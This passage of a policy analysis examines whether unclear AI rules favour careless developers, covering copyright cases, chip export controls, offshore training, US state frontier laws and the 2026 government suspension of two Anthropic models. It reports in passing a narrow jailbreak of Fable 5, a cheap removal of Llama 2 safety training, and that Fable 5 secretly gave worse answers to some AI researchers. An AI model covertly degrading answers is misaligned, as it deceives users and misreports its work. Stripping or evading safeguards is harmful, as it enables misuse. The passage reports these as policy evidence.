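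The British rule is better described as strict than unclear. Many copyright owners told the government that the law had little or no ambiguity and that their real problem was enforcing it. Developers complain of legal risk, but the owners seem to be right on the main point, because a company that copies protected works in Britain for commercial training usually needs a license.

It's harder to tell whether this strict rule has driven training out of Britain. Britain's share of the AI models that researchers count as notable fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier but says energy prices and chip supply may also explain the decline. In a survey it cites, around a third of British AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. More than 25% mentioned better funding and a larger market as reasons, while just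 over 10% mentioned the regulatory environment, which covers much more than copyright.

The government nevertheless claims in its assessment that current law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models in Britain. This could be true even if copyright isn't the reason most training happens abroad. A developer that couldn't get enough electricity for a British data center would train elsewhere even if Parliament let it copy any work.

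In its 2025 submission to the British consultation, OpenAI warned that companies choose where to train partly by regulatory clarity. It also asked for a looser rule, with a broad exception for data mining, and opposed the government's plan to let copyright owners opt out. A law that plainly required developers to pay for every work would have been clear, but it wouldn't have given OpenAI what it wanted. Most copyright owners disliked the opt-out plan too, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred that plan and would gather more evidence. Britain still has a strict rule, and developers now have less idea what will replace it.

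All of this is weak evidence about which developers are careful with dangerous AI. Anthropic, for example, had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and also agreed to one of the largest copyright settlements in history.

### Copyright claims against models trained abroad

The European Union has tried to make training abroad less attractive. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy that includes a way to respect opt-outs. The EU explains in the Act's preamble that this duty applies wherever the training happened, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules.

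But the AI Act's preamble isn't binding in the way its articles are, and the Act didn't change the territorial basis of copyright. If a developer ignored European opt-outs while training a model in Texas and then sold the model in Paris, it might break the AI Act without having infringed European copyright during training. The AI Office could fine the developer, but the owner of the copied work might have no claim over the copying.

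On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court became the first European court to find that training conducted entirely outside the EU could lead to liability under German copyright law, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). The court ruled mostly in favor of GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, in its case against the American music generator Suno. Suno had taken six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", from YouTube, and its models could reproduce recognizable versions from simple prompts.

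Two parts of the court's reasoning matter for offshore training. First, it found that versions of the model stored on German servers contained the songs, so storing the model there was itself copying. Second, it claimed jurisdiction over the training in the United States, applied American law to it, and decided that Suno's copying wasn't fair use. The court ordered the company to stop copying the songs for training, even in the United States.

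Suno can appeal. The court based its power over American conduct on a German law about collecting societies, so a record company or a newspaper might not be able to rely on it. Suno is an American company that trained at home, so it didn't go abroad to escape German law. But the case does show that a British or German developer may not escape German law by training in America.

The Munich ruling is hard to reconcile with the High Court's decision in London that Stable Diffusion wasn't a copy of Getty's pictures. The evidence differed, since GEMA could show that Suno's model reproduced whole melodies, while Getty had dropped its claim about the model's images. But a developer that trains in the United States can't be sure whether a European court will treat its finished model as an illegal copy. An adviser to the EU's highest court has added to the risk by suggesting that Google could be liable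 when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Companies with large European sales have the most to lose from this regulatory uncertainty. So far they have kept selling there, whereas the selection claim implies that they would withhold models from Europe and others would take their customers. When OpenAI lost a similar case to GEMA over song lyrics in November 2025, it appealed instead of withdrawing ChatGPT from Germany.

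Britain considered requiring any model imported into the country to have been developed in compliance with British copyright law. The government warned that some overseas developers might respond by delaying their best models or leaving the British market. They would be responding to the rule's strictness, not necessarily to uncertainty, since the rule could be very clear.

### Chinese developers and American chips

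The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed weaker versions that it could still sell there, including the H800 that DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the US government restricted those too, and began requiring a license for sales to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. A Chinese developer then needed a license to buy restricted chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could still rent chips there that belonged to someone else.

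In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one such run. Four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. The company had rented through a Singapore subsidiary before. As checks in Singapore became stricter, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with local directors.

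Larger developers have done the same. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among the companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, which had collected a large stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions tightened, was an exception and trained in China.

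These reports are the best available evidence that developers move training runs offshore for legal reasons. It is fairly clear that developers went abroad to rent good chips because a strict American rule had made them scarce in China. The practice grew when the rule tightened, which fits this explanation. DeepSeek's decision to stay fits too, since a company with enough chips had less reason to leave.

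Uncertainty may have made renting more attractive. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, agreed to allow sales again in July, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A Chinese company that didn't know which chips it could buy next year had a reason to rent rather than build, because renting is easier to reverse. This is the standard result in the theory of investment under uncertainty. But uncertainty only explains why a company would rent, and the company rented abroad because of the shortage.

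There is little sign that these runs were less safe than they would have been in China. The developers were the same, and they still had to satisfy Chinese regulators before offering a model to the Chinese public. In the winter 2025 edition of the safety index, Alibaba, which trained abroad, got a D-, and DeepSeek, which trained at home, got a D. In the summer 2026 edition, Alibaba got a D- again and DeepSeek got an F. Two companies are too few to establish the effect of location, but these grades don't suggest that going abroad made a developer more careless.

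Security is a more plausible problem. A developer that rents from a foreign data center gives another company physical access to the machines that hold its model. This risk is smaller for Alibaba because it publishes the weights of many of its models. It would be greater for a developer whose safety measures depended on keeping the weights secret.

### The withdrawn chip rule and the law on renting

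In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have made it harder to build large data centers in many of the countries where Chinese companies rent chips. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced limits on how many they could import. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

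Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Until then, anyone planning a data center in Malaysia had spent four months guessing whether the limits would ever apply. This uncertainty didn't obviously favor careless developers. A cautious builder might have waited, as the theory predicts, but the withdrawal then removed a strict rule for everyone.

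American export law covers shipments of goods, software and technology, but the Commerce Department has generally not treated renting remote access to a computer as an export. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. When it later withdrew the diffusion rule, it warned data centers that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would use a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to restricted chips as it controls exports. The bill still needed Senate approval.

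At the time of the 2025 reports, the law fairly clearly allowed a Chinese company to rent chips abroad to train an ordinary commercial model. A company that did so was using a gap in a strict rule rather than exploiting a vague one.

The data center owner's position was less clear. The owner knows who signs the contract and how many chips the customer uses, but usually not what the model will be for. A cautious owner might turn away Chinese customers, who might then go to a less cautious one. This resembles the selection claim, except that business shifts toward data center owners who are less cautious about export law, while the developers stay the same. There is no good public evidence on how many customers have moved between data centers for this reason.

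### Manus and the limits of leaving China

Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own, attracted worldwide attention when it launched in March 2025. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company wasn't a frontier developer, because Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. But its departure from China is the best-documented case of an AI company moving its staff and headquarters between legal systems.

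In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Butterfly Effect. New American rules restricted investment in Chinese AI companies, though it was debatable whether they covered a company that built on other developers' models. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), this allowed it to get around the restrictions.

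On December 29, 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation almost immediately. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the investigation. China's economic planning agency then blocked the deal on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it.

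Undoing the purchase took months. Meta cut Manus and its staff off from its own internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day of the purchase. It blamed regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" but didn't say which ones, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The founders were running the company again by September, although China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described its ownership as unsettled, with talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

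Manus seems to have left China mainly to get American money, which a fairly strict American rule made hard to accept while the company was based there. Uncertainty about whether the rule applied may have added to the pressure to leave. Unlike Facebook, which only transferred its users' contracts, Manus moved people and work. But nothing suggests that it became less careful in Singapore. The safety index doesn't cover Manus, and no regulator or independent tester has published a comparison of its products before and after the move.

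The most damaging uncertainty came later, from China. Manus and Meta appear to have believed that a company based in Singapore could sell itself to an American buyer, and they learned otherwise only after completing the sale. Other Chinese founders now know that moving their headquarters may not put them beyond Beijing's reach. Some may stay in China, and others may leave before they have anything the government wants to keep. China's proposed export controls on AI technology could clarify what they can take with them.

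### No known run to escape a safety rule

Companies have often threatened to leave because of safety laws. In 2024, OpenAI warned that a California bill requiring developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. The governor vetoed that bill but in September 2025 signed a milder one, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

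A developer could have quietly moved a training run abroad, because companies seldom say exactly where they trained a model. If the run used several data centers at once, even the developer's employees might disagree about which country's law influenced the choice of locations. The lack of a known case is therefore only moderate evidence that no developer has done this.

Moving a training run elsewhere would do very little to help a developer avoid most current safety laws. The AI Act and China's rules for generative AI depend on where a developer offers its service. California's law is aimed at developers of large models, and renting chips in another state or country doesn't change who developed the model. A company would have to pay for the move and accept the security risks, then follow the same rules when it released the model.

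This could change if a government restricted training itself, for example by requiring a license for runs above a certain size. A developer could then benefit from training abroad, as Chinese companies do under the chip controls. It would still need a country with enough chips and electricity, and the United States currently influences where most of the best chips go.

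## The United States in 2026: permission to release without written rules

American developers worked under two kinds of regulation in 2026. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that specified what frontier developers had to publish and report, and nobody has identified a frontier developer that left because of them. The federal government had no such law, but in June it forced Anthropic to take two models offline and got OpenAI to limit the release of three more. These two developers have the best grades in the safety index, but officials probably singled them out for what their models could do, and there is little evidence that careless American competitors took their customers.

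### State laws and the threat to leave

California's SB 1047 would have created a state board to oversee the largest models. OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs away, and its letter opposing the bill quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere wouldn't have exempted them, because the bill covered any company that did business in the state. OpenAI mainly argued for federal policies, which it said could provide "clarity and certainty", instead of a patchwork of state laws.

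Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He worried about holding back innovation but didn't mention companies leaving. He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" and left courts to decide what that meant, but Newsom didn't object to this uncertainty.

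Three states have since passed narrower laws:

| State | Law | Signed | What it added | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | An oversight office, and 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days | January 2027 |
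| Illinois | SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly audits by an independent outsider | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

All three state laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that the laws cover only the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and that only state attorneys general can enforce them.

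These laws are fairly clear because they mostly ask developers to write down what they do and then do it. John Bailey, who compares them in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. However, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists choices that California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. But a violation in California costs at most $1 million, so a frontier developer risks little by guessing wrong about what the law requires.

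Leaving California would also achieve little. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as some companies did with Europe's privacy law. Elon Musk announced the best-known departures from California in July 2024, when he said SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas. He blamed a state law about transgender students rather than AI regulation, and the next month he publicly supported SB 1047.

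OpenAI has since changed its position. It and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI now calls the three laws the basis for a national standard built by the states, or "reverse federalism". The new laws match one another and demand less than SB 1047 did, and either difference could explain the change. Illinois requires audits, a requirement from SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53, and OpenAI supported the bill anyway. This is slight evidence that the company wanted consistent rules and not only lenient ones.

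### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Its allies in Congress put a ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures that year, of which almost 150 became law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy.

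The Justice Department also set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes its first success. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, which was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The task force joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later. xAI, which has an F for safety, therefore escaped the law, but so did all its competitors, and the law had little to do with catastrophic risk.

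The frontier laws have survived so far. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn the three states' template into federal law, require independent assessments of large models and override other state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed in December about whether federal law should override state laws.

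A developer preparing for Illinois's 2028 audits therefore doesn't know whether it will ever be audited. If Congress overrides the law, a company that put off preparing will have saved money, as companies did when the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems. But an audit costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the savings are unlikely to affect which developers get ahead.

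### How two models went offline

Federal policy toward frontier models changed much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, describes the official reaction in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. A few weeks later Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely.

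On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The order stated that this part of it did not authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

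Agencies had until August 1 to set all this up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in the meantime, nobody had defined a covered frontier model. Even afterwards, a developer would have to ask the government whether its model qualified, because the test was secret. The report also notes that companies taking part might face more probing questions about their training data and safety test results. A developer could avoid those questions by not taking part.

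Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, on June 9, without waiting for August. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests about dangerous subjects and sent others to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, remained restricted.

On June 12, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It relied on export control law, which the government more often uses to keep chips and weapons technology out of other countries. Anthropic had no way to check which of its users were American, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation and advised other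 companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

In late June OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after the department reviewed its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back the next day. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, so each company lost roughly two or three weeks.

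### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

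The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. An official gave Axios a somewhat different explanation for the suspension, saying the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. The timing fits this account, since Trump's June 2 order had given agencies 30 days to start improving the security of their computer systems, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. If this was the main reason, better safeguards might have shortened the suspension but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

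One can reasonably defend what the government did. Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous this kind of model could be, and then someone found a way around some of the public version's safeguards. Officials couldn't be sure how serious the problem was. If it was serious and they left Fable 5 online, attacks on hospitals and banks might cause irreversible harm, while taking the model offline was easy to reverse.

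Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

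Anthropic also admitted, as it had when it released the model, that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. So it relied on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and on watching for people who used them. Anthropic wrote that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear process set out in law.

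These are Anthropic's descriptions of its own product, and it had a lot of money at stake. But outsiders can check the comparison with GPT-5.5 fairly easily, and the government left GPT-5.5 on sale. So the jailbreak alone probably doesn't explain the order, unless officials thought Fable 5 could do much more than the demonstration had shown.

### Ball's criticism of both sides

Ball criticized the administration for its secrecy and inconsistency. He wrote that there was no text to analyze and no actual policy to criticize. Everything officials had said or signed suggested that Anthropic was free to release Fable 5. Officials then had to judge how severe a jailbreak was, a technical question, with little time, limited expertise and a strong dislike of the company.

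But Ball also thought Anthropic had been naive. It had made itself a political enemy of the administration by fighting it over export controls and state laws and by supporting Democratic candidates, so it should have been much more careful with the release, whatever the order said. He thought that in practice every frontier developer now needed "an explicit green light from the government". He also criticized Fable 5 itself, which at first had secretly given worse answers to people doing certain kinds of AI research. Ball called this unfair, and Anthropic quickly changed it.

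Ball compared the situation with medicine. When the Food and Drug Administration rejects a drug, it has to explain its reasons in writing, and the law limits what those reasons can be. The company can appeal, first within the agency and then in court. Ball wants Congress to give frontier AI similar protections, though he doesn't want a copy of the agency. He has since gone to work for OpenAI, as Ziosi's report notes.

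The criticism of the government seems stronger than the criticism of Anthropic. The voluntary review didn't exist yet, and Anthropic had already involved the government in testing, which weakens the argument that it should have been more careful in a hostile political climate. Still, it could have agreed to pause when officials asked. Pausing would have lost it some sales, which it ended up losing anyway.

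### Did unclear rules punish care?

Unclear rules favor less careful developers when careful ones have more to lose, developers that wait lose their market, and the government later judges developers without considering how careful they were. The June episode fits the last condition best. By Anthropic's account, the government took Fable 5 offline even though its testers had found the model's safeguards better than those of any earlier model. The government didn't identify a safety standard the company had failed to meet. In August it completed its framework for evaluating models but didn't publish it.

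The other conditions fit less well. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, since by its own count it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. In the worked example, a developer with that much to lose would have waited, but Anthropic went ahead, perhaps because an order signed a week earlier had ruled out mandatory licenses and made punishment look unlikely. Legal doubt therefore didn't hold back the most careful developer, and the government stopped it after the launch.

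Waiting also did less harm than it might have. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 throughout the suspension, but the government limited OpenAI's next model before Anthropic's models were back. Some customers turned to Chinese models. Three weeks is long enough to annoy customers and make companies reconsider depending on one supplier, but short compared with the delays in most of the older cases.

Transformer couldn't tell whether officials acted against Anthropic for safety reasons or to hurt a company they disliked. The political quarrel may well explain why they gave Anthropic so little warning or detail. But OpenAI had much better relations with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks. The government also lifted the order while its main dispute with Anthropic, over military contracts, was still in court. Politics probably affected how harshly officials acted more than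 whether they acted.

There is no good evidence that officials punished Anthropic for testing its models or publishing its concerns. They may have paid closer attention to Mythos because Anthropic had warned about it so loudly. By contrast, Sacks praised OpenAI when it released a model he considered similar. If other developers conclude that warnings attract trouble, they may say less about what their models can do. That would weaken their safety cultures without moving any AI development between companies.

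OpenAI's treatment weakens the selection claim, because the government wasn't restricting only the most careful developer. A weaker version still holds. Both companies rank near the top for safety as well as capability, so restrictions on the most capable models will not affect less careful developers whose models are less capable. But a published rule would have the same effect. If Congress required a 30-day delay for every model above a certain level of hacking ability, Anthropic and OpenAI would be among the first to wait, because of the rule's strictness and coverage rather than any uncertainty about it.

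The lack of written rules does seem to favor developers with friends in the government. A company that can call the right official will learn what the government wants sooner than one that can't. Political connections have no obvious relation to safety. xAI could benefit from them, but so could a careful company that had stayed out of party politics.

Requiring permission also makes it harder for a company to get ahead by launching first and waiting for a ruling, as careless cryptocurrency exchanges did. American AI developers now seem to be somewhere between those exchanges and the makers of medical devices, who need approval before they sell. The AI developers have no formal duty to ask for permission, but they know the government may shut down a model it didn't approve.

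### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts is a better example of business moving away from a careful developer, but unclear rules had little to do with it. Anthropic had let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk to national security, which can exclude a company from defense contracts. According to Chatham House, no American company had ever received this label.

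OpenAI took over some of the work. It announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network in February 2026, within hours of the decision to label Anthropic. xAI had agreed earlier that week to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Of the two replacements, OpenAI ranks slightly below Anthropic in the safety index and xAI far below. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its share of the work may have gone to a company with similar limits.

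The Pentagon had made clear that a company would lose its contract unless it dropped its restrictions, and Anthropic knew this when it kept them. The government was choosing the suppliers that placed the fewest restrictions on it, and a clearer rule would have selected for such suppliers more efficiently. The label was harder to predict because the government had never used it on an American company. Anthropic challenged it in court.

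On June 5 Trump signed a national security memorandum that may extend the same policy. Chatham House reported that it told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes instructions to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that any AI systems the government adopts are reliable and controllable, but it doesn't mention ending contracts. If Chatham House is right, a developer that wants federal business has a clear reason to drop some of its restrictions.

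The government didn't stop using Anthropic's models entirely after the Pentagon labeled the company a risk. Chatham House also reported that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency, another part of the military establishment, use Mythos for cyber operations against foreign adversaries. The agency apparently thought the model was too useful to give up.

A company's refusal to support certain military uses is also only one sign of its safety culture. It shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money over a principle, an important part of the definition, but not how well the company finds and fixes dangerous behavior in its models.

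### An invitation from Austria

Austria invited Anthropic to relocate there. Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco, and it had good reasons to stay.

Moving to Austria wouldn't have freed Anthropic's existing models from American export controls. The June order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and sending the models' weights to Vienna would have been an export, which the Commerce Department could have blocked. An Austrian company would also need American chips, which the US government can restrict. Most of Anthropic's employees and many of its customers were in the United States. The government could also have treated a departure as a further provocation.

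Austria could have offered Anthropic a more predictable legal system, but a stricter one on paper. Anthropic already had to follow the European Union's AI Act to sell its models in Austria, and moving its research there would have given European authorities more power over it. The move would have resembled that of Roger Pedersen, the stem cell scientist who left California for Britain's stricter but steadier rules. It would have left the United States with one fewer of its more careful developers, even though Anthropic would not have been escaping supervision.

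### Safety talks and antitrust law

Developers also faced legal uncertainty about cooperating with each other. Courts can punish competitors under American antitrust law for agreeing to limit what they sell, so developers that wanted to slow down together, or to promise not to release a certain kind of model, had to worry that a court would treat their safety agreement as a cartel.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk supported the call. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't have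 to wait for one.

In theory, this kind of uncertainty hurts careful developers more. A company that wants to coordinate on safety has to risk a lawsuit or give up the talks, while a company with no interest in safety loses nothing by staying away. This matters particularly because some developers' promises to pause depend on what competitors do, and those promises will be harder to keep if lawyers won't let the companies discuss them.

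But the plaintiffs sued SpaceXAI, whose predecessor xAI got an F in the safety index, as well as Anthropic, so the lawsuit didn't single out careful companies. Legal exposure also doesn't fully explain how companies behave, either here or in the dispute over Europe's code of practice. Amodei and Altman responded differently to the same law, although both run large American companies with a lot to lose.

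When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify for developers which safety talks are legal, without legalizing anything new. An exemption would also loosen the law, and companies might use it to protect their profits.

### Developers ask for written rules

By the end of the year, leading developers wanted Congress to write some rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

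Axios reported in December that Sacks had called this plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. Even rules that sound demanding can do this. A large company can afford a compliance department, while a new competitor may not be able to, and a mandatory delay might help whichever company is already ahead.

The state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic supported are a weak example of this, because their strongest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and so mostly burden the companies that asked for them. Amodei's plan would also give the government more power over Anthropic's research than it has now.

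A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress gives critics better evidence. The Next Web reported in October that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent risk of catastrophe in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws and let outside evaluators work without a license. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

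After the events of June, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want courts to check the government's decisions. The bill would have made it much clearer when officials could take a model offline, but also much harder for them to do it. A company can honestly want both. If such a bill became law, it would be a mistake to attribute everything that followed to greater clarity.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Members of the newly elected Congress had shown interest in strict AI legislation, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who preferred light regulation.

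## Open and closed release when the rules are unclear

Unclear rules can push a developer toward either form of release. It might keep its model on its own service so that it can switch the model off after a bad ruling, or publish the weights because nobody can recall them if the government orders the model switched off. In practice, Meta, OpenAI and the main Chinese developers seem to have chosen mostly for commercial reasons. Customers have moved in large numbers to cheap Chinese open-weight models, some of which come from developers with poor safety grades. But they began moving months before the US government forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and price explains the shift better than the law does.

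### What people can do after a release

Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights private, so it could shut off the model for every customer on the day the government's order arrived. If it had published the weights, it could have stopped offering downloads, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the model and passed it on.

| After release | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping all use | The developer can switch the model off | Nobody can delete every copy |
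| Fixing a dangerous flaw | The developer updates its service | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one remains |
| Watching for misuse | The developer can see requests and ban accounts | Only whoever runs a copy can do this |
| Keeping safeguards in place | Users have to trick the model | Users can retrain the model to remove them |
| Outside research | The developer decides who gets access | Anyone with enough computing power can study the model |

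In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Governments still have some power over open-weight models, because many customers use them through a hosting company rather than on their own machines. An order to those companies would make a model harder for most people to use, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded it. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers open models generally better for transparency and auditing, but easier for bad actors to abuse.

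### Two opposite incentives

Publishing weights resembles building the factory in Pindyck's example, because the developer can't undo it. A developer that starts with a closed release can still publish the weights a year later, once the law is clear. The theory of option value therefore predicts that legal uncertainty favors closed release, especially for a developer with a lot of exposure.

Fear of liability adds to this. A stranger can retrain an open-weight model and use it to commit a crime, and the original developer often can't predict whether a court would hold it partly responsible. Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, worried that it would make developers responsible for copies altered by others.

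The incentive to publish comes partly from exemptions for technology that is already public, which lawmakers often grant because restricting it achieves little. The withdrawn AI diffusion rule, for example, didn't cover published weights, so a developer could have avoided its export limits by publishing a model's weights. Customers may also prefer a model that no government can take away, especially when officials issue orders without written rules.

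Publishing a model's weights protects people's use of it, but regulators can still fine the developer or keep its other products off the market. Developers with few assets or customers in a country therefore have the strongest incentive to publish before the legal questions there are settled. If such developers also tend to be less careful, unclear rules could favor careless open-weight releases.

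### Europe's exemption for open models

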